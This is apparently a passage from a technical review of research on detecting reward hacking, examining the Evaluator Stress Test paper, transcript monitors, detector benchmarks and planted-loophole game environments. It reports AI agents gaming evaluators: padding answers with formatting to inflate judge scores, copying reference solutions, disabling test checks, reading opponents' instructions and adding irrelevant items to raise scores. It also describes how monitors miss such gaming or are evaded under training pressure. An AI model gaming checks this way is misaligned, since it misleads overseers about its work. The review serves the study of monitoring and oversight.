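| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar judges | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
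| Diverse judges | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 1.50 |

The diverse judges disagree ten times as much, but their average is about twice as accurate by this measure. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate one.

More data from the same judges cannot solve this. If all four give an extra point to answers with bullet points, their scores are the same as if bullet points made answers one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so telling them apart requires an outside signal of quality. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a policy trained on the average score gains little by fooling one judge but can gain a lot from an error they all share.

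Disagreement between judges can therefore be used in place of a search for errors specific to one judge. If a policy learns an odd way to score well with one reward model, its scores from the others will probably not rise too. In Abahana's data, however, the two outside judges' scores moved in opposite directions in only 15 of the 127 reward-hacking cases, so an alarm based on their disagreement would have missed most of them.

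A judge from another model family could serve as the outside signal, but it also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of outside judge could reverse the conclusion on open-ended prompts. An exact check, such as whether the final number is right, is much better where one exists.

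### Warnings before gaming is visible

Tracking works only after some gaming has happened, because until then people have nothing to mark down. Other methods look for earlier signs. Wang and colleagues describe the Cluster Separation Index, which flags outputs that are extreme outliers in a reward model's internal representation. An outlier may be unusual without being a case of gaming, but the method needs no human scores and could help choose which outputs people should check.

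Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied models that were rewarded for writing code that passed exploitable tests. They measured whether a model could judge if code was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about the difference. This ability appeared before sustained reward hacking. A score based on the model's answers to direct questions predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would become, even while the visible rate of hacking was low.

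Abahana also trained a simple classifier to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 and found 79% of the cases, but only 17% of its warnings were correct. These results may overstate how well it gives early warning. The classifier predicted reward hacking after a high judge score and a low proxy score, but scores that are unusually high or low by chance tend to move back towards the average at the next checkpoint. The judge's score would then fall and the proxy's would rise, which is how the study defines reward hacking. The training and test data also shared prompts and training runs, which may have inflated the results.

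### What to do when the alarm goes off

Akter and colleagues connect their detector to training in a closed loop. At each checkpoint, they sample a batch of outputs and run the detector on it. If the detector flags more than 10% of the batch, they apply one or more of three treatments and continue training.

- The format penalty lowers the scores of flagged outputs by 20%. It would cut the padded summary's score from 8.2 to about 6.6, well below the concise summary's 8.1.
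- Judge randomisation varies the judge, so that a quirk of one judge no longer pays every time. It does not help with errors that all the judges share.
- Data filtering removes the flagged outputs from the training data.

The 10% trigger is quite sensitive. With the recall of 78.6% and false-positive rate of 6.2% given earlier, the detector flags 10% of outputs on average when only about 5% are gaming. Nearly six in ten flagged outputs are then not gaming, but the format penalty and the filter still apply to them. Even with no gaming at all, a batch of 100 would exceed the trigger by chance just under 5% of the time.

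Akter and colleagues report the following results for language models.

| Treatment | Human win rate | Judge–human correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 52.1% | 0.61 |
| Format penalty only | 60.4% | 0.82 |
| Judge randomisation only | 58.7% | 0.79 |
| Data filtering only | 56.3% | 0.75 |
| All three | 60.4% | 0.82 |
| All except format penalty | 57.2% | 0.76 |
| All except judge randomisation | 57.6% | 0.78 |
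| All except data filtering | 60.0% | 0.81 |
| Extra compute, no detector | 54.2% | 0.65 |
| Extra filtering, no detector | 53.8% | 0.63 |

The full treatment raised the win rate by 8.3 percentage points. Extra compute alone raised it by 2.1, leaving about 6 points to attribute to the treatment itself. If each win rate came from 300 comparisons, the standard error of that 6-point difference would be about 4 points.

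The table's results conflict on which treatments helped. The format penalty alone did exactly as well as all three treatments together, which suggests that the other two added nothing. But removing judge randomisation from the full set lowered the win rate to 57.6%, which is 2.8 points below the format penalty alone, even though that version still included the penalty and data filtering. For both results to be right, data filtering would have to cancel a third of the penalty's benefit, yet it raised the win rate by 4.2 points when used alone and by 0.4 when added to the other two. The treatments might interact this way, but noise or an error in one of the results seems at least as likely.

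The controls also leave open how much the detector itself contributes. The best test in the table is filtering, which did 2.5 points better with the detector than without it. The format penalty has no such comparison. A developer could apply a mild penalty to headers and bullet points from the first step, without any detector, and might get much of the same benefit. The closed loop is justified only if the detector-triggered penalty beats this simpler one.

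### When the detector becomes part of the evaluator

The format penalty changes what the policy is trained to do. If J is the judge's score, the policy now maximises

J′ = 0.8 × J for flagged outputs, and J for all others.

The detector is now part of the evaluator, and J′ is a new proxy with errors of its own. Training favours outputs that the detector doesn't flag, whether or not they are better, so fewer flags are no longer good evidence of less gaming. When Akter and colleagues tested deliberate evasion, EST's precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9%.

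Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this problem more generally in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write code, answer medical questions and write short biographies, with rewards that could be gamed on each task. During training, they monitored for reward hacking with either an LLM judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

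A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Four LLM judges did about equally well on a fixed set of labelled code, but the policy trained with the most capable of them as monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with the main judge. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy because, as with verifiers, a policy can't learn to exploit errors that have no pattern.

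How a developer uses the monitor also matters. Light or rare penalties did not stop reward hacking. Heavier ones suppressed it better but made the monitor a larger part of the reward, which increased the risk that training would undermine it. Dropping flagged outputs from training puts less pressure on the monitor than penalising them. This helped preserve the probes but made no difference for LLM judges.

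With better designs, Wong and colleagues reduced flattering answers in the medical task to the rate of a model trained without the flawed reward, and accuracy fell little or not at all. They still emphasise that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance. Keeping a second monitor out of training is a sensible precaution, but even monitors that play no part in the reward can become less accurate during training.

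A developer can instead use an alarm to stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the evaluator or the training data. This puts much less pressure on the detector than a penalty at every step, but some remains, because a developer who restarts a run until the alarm no longer goes off is still selecting policies by the detector's score.

Changing the data can also help before a run starts. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts the onset of detectable hacking without carrying out the full training run. On a dataset of 325 coding runs, its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time. Using its forecasts to order the problems and identify risky prompts delayed hacking by 96.6%, nearly doubling the time before it started.

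Easier problems seem to reduce hacking, but the order matters. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, all unmonitored runs on the hardest problems learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easiest. Yet *SimHack* found that presenting problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Perhaps easy problems help only while they remain in the training mix, because they let the policy earn reward without hacking. An easy-to-hard order removes them just as legitimate solutions become harder to find.

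## What the Evaluator Stress Test's own experiments establish

Penalising outputs or restarting a run based on a detector's flags makes sense only if most of the flags are right. Akter and colleagues report how often their flags were right in two sets of experiments, one with language models and one with reinforcement learning agents in games and simulators. Only the language model experiments used perturbations.

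### The language-model experiments

Akter and colleagues trained Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising text, following instructions, handling requests that raise safety concerns, and answering questions at length with citations. They trained the models with DPO or RLHF and used GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. They tried every combination, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions. People labelled 1,200 outputs, 300 for each task. Most of these tests used the full detector, which combines EST with correlation tracking and a check on whether the reasoning is valid.

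Testing every combination is a strength because it shows whether a result depends on one judge or one training method. Gaming was more frequent with GPT-4 as the judge in all 16 matched comparisons, by 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points. This is somewhat smaller than the 3–5% that Akter and colleagues mention. Across all 32 conditions, gaming made up 14% to 22% of outputs, averaging about 18%.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether the detector would mistake real progress for gaming. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of outputs that had improved for legitimate reasons. This test is important because developers would run the method during training, when they hope most changes are improvements.

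### The headline comes from one condition

The abstract reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall for the language-model experiments as a whole, but these are exactly the results for a single condition, summarisation by the 8-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO and judged by GPT-4. The table compares them with averages over more conditions.

| Results included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
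| Headline, and the one summarisation condition | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.763 |
| Eight conditions in the main results table (8B model, DPO) | 72.0% | 75.6% | 0.737 |
| All 32 conditions | 72.7% | 76.1% | 0.744 |
| "Overall" figures given elsewhere in the paper | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |

The last row averages five results. Four are for summarisation and instruction following with each judge, and the fifth is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that isn't among the four main tasks. The average leaves out the safety and citation tasks.

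By any of these averages, a little under three quarters of the flags are correct, and the detector finds about three quarters of the gaming. But figures from the top and bottom rows aren't directly comparable, because they differ by about 3 points of F1 for the same detector.

Akter and colleagues seem to have made this kind of comparison when they chose the threshold for G. They report a recall of 75.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 78.6% at 0.6. Raising a threshold can only remove flags, so recall on the same outputs cannot rise. The two figures probably describe different sets of outputs, in which case they don't show that 0.6 is better than 0.5.

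The 32 results are also surprisingly alike. If the 1,200 labelled outputs were spread evenly, each condition would have 37 or 38, about seven of them gaming. Recall measured on seven cases has a standard error of about 16 percentage points and can only take values such as 71% (five of seven) or 86% (six of seven). Yet all 32 recall figures lie between 72.5% and 80.1%. Results this similar would require far more labels than the paper describes, or a way of pooling data across conditions that Akter and colleagues do not explain. Until they do, small differences between conditions, such as the slightly better results for summarisation, deserve little weight.

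It is also hard to know exactly what the labels mean. Akter and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's checklist that they did not publish their full annotator instructions, which would have determined how annotators labeled many borderline cases.

### How much the stress test adds

How much worse the detector performs without EST is a better test of EST than the full detector's accuracy. Akter and colleagues made this comparison and also tested a range of simpler methods on the same 1,200 outputs. Here are some of the results.

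| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of the answer | 52.1% | 54.8% | 0.534 |
| Bullet points and headers | 55.8% | 57.2% | 0.565 |
| Disagreement between judges | 66% or 67% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Combining several judges | 67.3% | 70.2% | 0.687 |
| Full detector without EST | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 |
| Judge with a prompt hardened against gaming | 71.3% | 68.7% | 0.700 |
| Full detector without correlation tracking | 69.2% | 72.1% | 0.706 |
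| Full detector without the reasoning check | 70.1% | 72.8% | 0.714 |
| Full detector | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |
| Full detector and hardened judge | 78.9% | 79.1% | 0.789 |

Removing EST from the detector lowers F1 by 4.0 points, more than removing either of the other two parts. If 18% of the 1,200 outputs (about 214) were gaming, the detector catches about nine more of them with EST and raises about seven fewer false alarms.

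Akter and colleagues don't report how many verdicts EST corrected and how many it made wrong, so we can't tell whether chance could explain a gain of this size. The gain is very unlikely to be luck if EST corrected 16 verdicts and made none wrong, but the same net gain would be much less convincing if it corrected 58 and made 42 wrong.

The simple methods at the top of the table did badly, which is mildly encouraging for EST. Many honest answers contain bullet points, so the amount of formatting alone is a poor sign of gaming, and it makes sense to check how the judge responds to formatting. However, most of the simpler methods are single checks, while the full detector combines three, so the comparison with and without EST is fairer than the comparison with the other methods.

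The full table of methods includes KL regularisation and best-of-n sampling, which are ways to train a model or choose its outputs, and Akter and colleagues do not explain how they turned these into detectors. The rows for correlation tracking alone and for the full detector without EST have the same precision, recall and F1, although the second should also include the reasoning check. The two rows may report the same experiment under different names.

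Hardening the judge's prompt is the easiest improvement in the table. Adding a hardened judge to the full detector raised F1 by 5.5 points, more than EST contributed to the detector without a hardened judge. The combination did best, but a developer with little time might reasonably start with the prompt.

To show that G measures more than length, Akter and colleagues report a weak correlation of 0.18 between the two, and an AUROC of 0.734 for G compared with 0.534 for length. The correlation supports their point. The AUROC figures are harder to use because they match the F1 scores of the full detector and the length method to three decimal places, which suggests that someone may have copied them from the wrong column. A detector that finds 78.6% of gaming at a false-positive rate of 6.2% must also have an AUROC of at least 0.737, and usually much more. So 0.734 cannot be that detector's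 AUROC on the same outputs, and it remains unclear how well G alone ranks outputs.

### Changes the detector had not seen

A detector tuned on one set of rewrites might work only with those rewrites. To check, Akter and colleagues replaced the original rewrites with the three kinds mentioned earlier, which alter tone, sentence order or connectives, and left the threshold at 0.6.

F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.709 when new rewrites replaced the original ones in the stress test. The detector scores 0.694 without any stress test, so the new rewrites kept only 1.5 of the 4.0 points that EST had added. The paper describes the 2.5-point drop as small, which it is relative to 0.734 but not relative to EST's contribution. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 brought F1 back up to 0.721. Using the original and new rewrites together gave 0.748, the best of the four results, which supports using a wide variety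 of rewrites in practice.

None of the three new changes affects layout. Since G compares changes in layout with changes in wording, the test must have treated at least some of the new changes as format variants, but Akter and colleagues don't say which. Holding out unfamiliar layout changes, such as turning a table into sentences, would have been more informative.

The detector transferred well to new tasks. When Akter and colleagues calibrated it on one of the four tasks and applied it to another, F1 was 0.5 to 2.2 points lower than when they calibrated it on that second task. Switching between the two judges lowered F1 by 1.6 or 2.1 points.

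The detector also worked on other model families. Akter and colleagues kept the thresholds they had set for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on which the detector's mean F1 was 0.732, and got 0.741 for Mistral-7B and 0.727 for Qwen-2-7B. This was the right choice, because retuning the thresholds for each model would have hidden any failure to generalise. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses determine what a policy learns to exploit, so different models trained against the same judge end up behaving similarly. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that a new judge is a harder test of the detector than a new model. The evidence that the detector generalises across judges is weaker, however, because they tested only two, both general-purpose language models.

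### Six detectors for reinforcement learning agents

The reinforcement learning study covers 15 environments: five Atari games, four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which simulated bodies learn to move, three grid mazes, and three small worlds designed to elicit gaming. Akter and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms and collected 15,247 episodes, each a complete attempt at a task. Three specialists labelled 2,156 of the episodes and agreed well (Cohen's κ = 0.85). They classed 21.3% of these as gaming.

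The team used these labels to test the detectors on combinations of environment and algorithm that it had kept out of training. It counted each of the other 13,091 episodes as gaming if at least three detectors flagged it. Testing the same detectors against those labels would be circular, so the team left those episodes out of its accuracy figures.

A weighted vote combines six detectors, which together reached a precision of 78.4%, a recall of 81.7% and an F1 of 0.800.

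| Detector | What triggers it | Needs the true reward? | F1 of the other five |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Specification gaming | The ratio of proxy to true reward moves far from normal | Yes | 0.758 |
| Proxy optimisation | The correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5 | Yes | 0.759 |
| Objective misalignment | The agent takes unusual sequences of actions | No | 0.787 |
| Exploitation patterns | The score is far outside the usual range | No | 0.789 |
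| Reward tampering | The rewards follow an odd statistical pattern | No | 0.792 |
| Wireheading | Something accesses or alters the reward calculation without permission | No | 0.796 |

None of the six perturbs anything. They only look for signs of trouble in an episode as it happened.

The two detectors that compare proxy and true reward matter most. Removing either one lowers F1 by about 4 points, while removing any of the others lowers it by at most 1.3. But a developer who could measure true reward in every episode could train on it directly. Most developers cannot measure it, so good results with true reward are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work without it. The labels may also depend on true reward, since a specialist would naturally check whether the agent achieved the true objective. If so, these two detectors' formulas partly duplicate the specialists' reasoning.

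Akter and colleagues ran their detectors on a recreation of the CoastRunners boat's behaviour. The specification-gaming detector flagged it with a confidence of 0.89 by comparing the checkpoints the boat collected with its progress in finishing the race. Anyone who has both numbers can already tell, without the detector, that the boat is going in circles.

The results for the rarer categories are also less precise than the results table suggests. Specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment account for 89.7% of the gaming episodes, which leaves about 47 labelled episodes for the other three categories together. At least one of those three must have 15 or fewer, which is too few to estimate recall to within the 3 or 4 points shown in the table for every category.

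### The same figures before the stress test existed

The paper's reinforcement learning study contains no perturbations because it predates the paper's introduction of EST. The same team published the first version in July 2025 as *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). That version describes the same 15 environments, five algorithms, 2,156 labelled episodes and six detectors. It reports a precision of 78.4%, a recall of 81.7% and a reduction in hacking of up to 54.6%, but does not mention a stress test. In January 2026, Akter and colleagues revised the paper, retitled it and introduced EST. The abstract now attributes the same precision and recall to EST.

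These figures therefore show how well six monitoring methods worked, two of which had access to the true reward, and are not evidence about perturbation testing.

The 54.6% reduction comes from combining four changes to the reward or the training process: rebalancing the rewards, restricting behaviour, rewarding several objectives at once, and adversarial training. It has no connection with perturbations either. The combination also reduced the agents' performance by 9.1%.

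Some of the 2026 paper's text does not match its updated results. The text still names a neural network with an F1 of 0.696 as the strongest rival method and gives the detectors' lead as at least 10.4 points. But the table now includes a method that reaches 0.705 by measuring how far an agent departs from a model trained to imitate experts, and the detectors lead that method by 9.5 points.

The original study's controlled experiment is useful even without EST. Across 600 training runs, Shihab and colleagues varied how often agents received rewards, how well the rewards matched the true objective, and how complex the reward function was. Better-matched rewards reduced hacking the most, as one would expect. More frequent rewards also reduced it, although frequent rewards caused the hacking in CoastRunners. The team designed the test environments to produce large contrasts and expects smaller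 effects elsewhere.

### Whether detection transfers between domains

Akter and colleagues present EST as one framework for both domains and test which of its parts transfer. They count a part as transferring if, without modification, it keeps at least 90% of its performance in the new domain. By this rule, they conclude that correlation tracking transfers directly, with an AUROC of 0.821 in reinforcement learning and 0.798 for language models.

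These numbers come from two detectors, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The reinforcement learning detector calculates the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 steps within an episode, and triggers when the correlation drops by more than 0.5. The language-model detector compares whole checkpoints and triggers when the drop exceeds its normal variation. No one calibrated a detector in one domain and ran it in the other.

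In the summarisation runs, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores fell by 0.23 with GPT-4 and by 0.21 with Llama-3-70B. The reinforcement learning threshold, a drop of 0.5, would probably have missed both declines. The idea that proxy and true scores should move together is useful in both settings, but a developer has to choose the measurements and the threshold again for each new one.

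Akter and colleagues tested transfer directly, but only within reinforcement learning. They trained the detectors on one family of environments and tested them on another without further adjustment.

| Trained on | F1 on Atari | F1 on MuJoCo | F1 on grid mazes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atari | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Grid mazes | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Akter and colleagues summarise the loss from transfer as 10 to 15 F1 points. Compared with detectors trained on the target family, the worst loss is 18 points, for detectors trained on MuJoCo and tested on Atari. The detectors kept less than 90% of their performance in all six transfers, so by the paper's own rule, the combined detector does not transfer from Atari games to grid mazes. That makes it hard to believe that it would transfer from Atari games to written summaries.

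Among the individual detectors, those that compare proxy and true reward lost 8% to 12% of their performance, while the one that looks for impossible scores lost 22%. This difference makes sense because the range of normal scores varies from game to game, while a gap between proxy and true reward means much the same thing everywhere.

### What the detectors got wrong

Akter and colleagues examined 50 false alarms and 50 missed cases from the reinforcement learning study.

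| False alarms | Share | Missed cases | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| New but legitimate strategies | 42% | Gaming too mild to reach the threshold | 38% |
| Random variation in rewards | 28% | Exploits outside the six categories | 26% |
| Poor play without gaming | 18% | Slow changes in behaviour | 22% |
| Other | 12% | Other | 14% |

The largest group of false alarms comes from treating unusual behaviour as suspicious. In one case, the detector for unusual actions flagged a simulated runner called HalfCheetah for moving backwards early in training. Trying this eventually led to a 12% improvement in energy efficiency, which a developer might have prevented by penalising the flagged episodes.

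Poor play causes false alarms because an incompetent agent, like one that games the proxy, may have a weak correlation between proxy and true reward. Incompetence can also be mistaken for gaming in perturbation tests in simulators.

The missed cases often involve gradual change. In one, a recommendation agent slowly moved towards clickbait. The specialists recognised this as manipulation, but the detector's divergence measure had reached only 0.24, below the threshold of 0.30. If a detector's baseline for normal behaviour updates during training, a slow enough change may never look abnormal. Akter and colleagues suggest tracking the baseline over longer periods and using different thresholds early and late in training.

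One of the team's examples of a correct detection is puzzling. They describe an agent in Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a bouncing ball, that tunnelled through the bricks, kept the ball bouncing at the top of the screen, and collected points continuously while making no progress towards completing the level. In the standard game, points come only from breaking bricks, and breaking them all completes the level, so an agent that scores is also making progress. Unless the team used a modified reward, which they do not mention here, the agent was playing well.

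### How often a flag would be right in practice

About 18% of the labelled language-model outputs were cases of gaming. A developer may face a much lower rate, especially early in a run, when a warning would be most useful. Precision falls as gaming becomes rarer, as the worked example at the start of the report showed. We can calculate how far it would fall for this detector if its recall stayed at 78.6% and its false-positive rate at 6.2%.

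If a share p of outputs is gaming, then

precision = 0.786p / (0.786p + 0.062(1 − p)).

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs.

| Share that is gaming | Gaming flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% | 1,336 | 515 | 72% |
| 10% | 786 | 558 | 58% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 2% | 157 | 608 | 21% |
| 0.3% | 24 | 618 | 4% |

At 17%, the formula gives a precision close to the one Akter and colleagues report. At 2%, about four in five flags are wrong.

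Real rates of cheating can be far below 18%. In reviews of its own tests, which NIST published, CAISI found that cheating accounted for successful solutions in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the figures were at least 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for disabling the checks. These are lower bounds, and they concern finished models that face automatic checks rather than models in training that face a judge, so EST isn't designed for such cases. Other detectors have a similar problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* (2026), which tests detectors on records of agents' behaviour, reports that the ratio of honest to hacked examples substantially affects performance.

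The false-positive rate is uncertain. Akter and colleagues give 5.1% in another table with the same precision and recall, and the 3.2% for legitimate improvements is lower again. At a 2% rate of gaming, precision would rise to 24% with the 5.1% figure and 33% with the 3.2% figure. Stricter audits of the variants would give 32% but would miss more gaming. Under any of these assumptions, most flags would be wrong.

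A precision of 21% is too low for training to penalise every flagged output automatically, because it would penalise about four honest outputs for each gamed one. The flags are still useful to human reviewers, who would find gaming in one flagged output out of five, compared with one out of fifty in a random sample. This would cut the work of finding each case by nine tenths. The detector would still miss about a fifth of the gaming, so reviewers should also check some unflagged outputs.

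### Code, data and replication

Other researchers could quickly settle many of these questions with the labelled outputs and the program that calculates G. They could check whether G ignores signs, recompute the results for each condition, and test whether the gain from EST exceeds chance.

The 2026 abstract says that benchmarks are released with all 2,156 episodes and 1,200 language-model instances, and the acknowledgements say that the code will be released upon acceptance. The 2025 version had already described its algorithms and datasets as publicly available, but neither version links to any of these materials. A preview of the conference page for Akter and colleagues' paper offers only the PDF and the checklist. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public repository or dataset, and no published independent replication.

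*Evaluator Stress Testing for Recommendation Quality Gaming Detection*, an anonymous and undated technical disclosure, appears to be the only reuse of the method outside the team. It proposes using the same ratio to find products or posts whose formatting has inflated their quality scores, and then ranking them lower. The abstract describes a design but reports no experiment, so it adds no evidence that the ratio works.

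## How detectors that read transcripts compare

The main alternative to EST is a transcript monitor, a language model that reads the task and the record of what the policy did, then estimates the probability that the policy gamed the evaluator. EST doesn't use information about how the policy produced an output.

A monitor can catch gaming that a score comparison misses. For example, a coding agent might find a file with the reference solution and copy it. The copied program is correct, so it would pass any new test, and only the command that opened the file would show what happened. A monitor can also detect failed attempts at gaming, which don't raise J but show a developer what the policy tends to try.

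When a model writes a summary in one go, however, a monitor has only the summary's text to read. If the judge overrates headers, a monitor with the same bias will also rate the summary as good, but EST could expose the bias.

A monitor may miss the effect of the decisive action even when the transcript shows that action. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matches four orders with delivery records. The score is the share of orders on the agent's list that the agent has marked complete. An agent that marks two of the four complete scores 50%, but it can raise its score to 67% by adding two irrelevant orders and marking them complete too.

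Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 25 scripted runs of this exploit, even when its prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress, though its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders. A small Llama monitor with the full action log flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs, but the reason it gave each time, that the agent had removed required orders, was false. Recalculating the score without the extra orders would have exposed the exploit. Kezendirane suggests prompting the monitor to do this but did not test it.

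### Six monitors on the same cases

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) converted eleven public datasets into a common format and sorted the behaviour into six categories: gaming through style, flattery, passing a check without a real solution, interfering with the test environment, rewriting the code that computes the reward, and deception. They then tested six language models as monitors, without further training, on 5,021 cases from six of the datasets. About half of these cases are gaming, and none involve flattery.

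Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools over many steps. The table uses a threshold of 50%, and its last two columns compare accuracy on the other four datasets with accuracy on these two.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, other four | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
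| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (no MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | 91.7% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The four strongest models with results for all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets. Their recall fell more, by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so the main problem was missed gaming rather than false alarms. GPT-5 Nano did better on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets, but only because it flagged so many honest answers in the others.

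This gap barely shows in the overall figures because MALT and TRACE supply only 19% of the cases. Qwen scores 80.2% on them and 96.1% on the rest, so its overall figure stays close to the latter. Pooling also affects AUROC, because many of the pairs it compares come from different datasets. A monitor can therefore raise its AUROC by ranking an obvious case of gaming in one dataset above an obviously honest answer in another, even if it can't separate the hard cases within either.

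The datasets also differ in length, type of gaming and labelling, so Quan and colleagues do not claim that tool use causes the gap. The 32,000-token limit excluded 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts, and the gap may be wider for these longer runs. Kezendirane reports that Martin and Roger found that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

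Monitors also rely on what the policy writes about its own actions. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 monitored agents working on a command line. Removing the agents' commentary lowered AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.92, but at a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of gaming the monitor caught fell from 82% to 44%.

Seeing the policy's reasoning doesn't help every monitor. When Quan and colleagues removed it, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a fixed set of 800 cases, but the AUROC of a much smaller Qwen model rose from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set.

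### Training a monitor on other people's datasets

Quan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model to answer yes or no when asked whether a transcript showed gaming. They left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the model on it. The table gives AUROC, and the trained model's scores are averages over three training runs.

| Dataset left out | Cases | Before training | After training |
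|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien's realistic hacks | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski's prompts | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average of the six | – | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training improved detection on five datasets, but made it much worse on the largest and helped little on TRACE. It also made the detector much more confident in some of its mistakes, which would matter if a developer used the probabilities to choose which transcripts people should read.

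When all six datasets contributed to both training and testing, AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.997. A developer who ran only this test could overestimate how well the model detects gaming, because the model had probably learned features of each dataset, such as the wording of its tasks, as well as signs of gaming. It did no better than chance when Quan and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions.

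They then tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for accurate probabilities instead of correct yes-or-no answers. With School of Reward Hacks left out of training, AUROC on that dataset rose from 0.862 to 0.879 rather than falling. They ran this experiment only once, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Who decides which cases are gaming

All these results depend on the labels, which Quan and colleagues took from the original datasets. They report that language models checked the labels for 2,146 of the 5,021 cases, people for 936, and a program for 334. The other 1,605 had no check beyond how they were produced. The 936 cases that people checked are exactly those in MALT and TRACE, where the monitors did worst. A monitor may be more likely to agree with labels from a similar model, though this pattern doesn't prove that the other labels are wrong.

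Most of the gaming in these datasets also came from models that researchers had prompted to game. Such models may game more openly than ones that discovered an exploit in training. Kezendirane cites Li and colleagues, who found that monitors trained on prompted cases often fail on gaming that arises during reinforcement learning.

Human labellers must agree on the goal as well as the behaviour. For the reinforcement learning study that became part of the EST paper, Shihab and colleagues had three researchers and two industry practitioners propose true objectives for each environment and settle their differences over three rounds. In an open-ended coding task, it can be much harder to tell a shortcut from a sensible use of available files.

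In a controlled task, a program can check whether a suspicious action inflated the score by replaying the run and undoing that action, as Kezendirane did for the order-matching task. If the score falls when the program restores required orders that the agent removed, the removal inflated the score. An agent that honestly recorded the wrong quantities keeps its score, even though its work is equally incomplete.

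Monitors face a harder test when honest failures can also have scores that are too high. Of 60 runs by a small agent, 14 contained an attempt at a known exploit and 35 were honest failures. With one prompt, a small Llama monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but flagged 20 of the 35 failures. With another prompt, it flagged no failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 attempts and flagged one failure.

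Gemini's AUROC was 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93) when the comparison included only honest failures with inflated scores. A preview version of the same model scored 0.960 in *RH-Detect*. The prompts and transcripts also differed, but the gap is large enough that treating either number as a general measure of the model's ability to detect gaming is unwise.

Two simple rules caught all 14 attempts with one false alarm. They should do well because they check for the same actions as the labels. Neither rule checks for adding irrelevant orders, so they missed that exploit completely.

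### Planting loopholes and recording their use

Another way to get reliable labels is to plant a loophole and have a program record every use of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues added a simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, an agent might find the hidden answer, a bug in the game's code, or files that let it read or alter its opponent's instructions.

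On average, the twelve models used these four kinds of loophole at rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rates also varied by loophole. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of the relevant runs but opened the hidden answer in only 10%.

The program records an agent's actions but not the reasons for them. The standard prompts didn't forbid looking at other files, so an agent might open one while exploring. Roth and colleagues point out that in repeated games of Wordle, a model that had used the hidden answer once almost always did so again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a model that treated the file as a permitted resource would also use it repeatedly.

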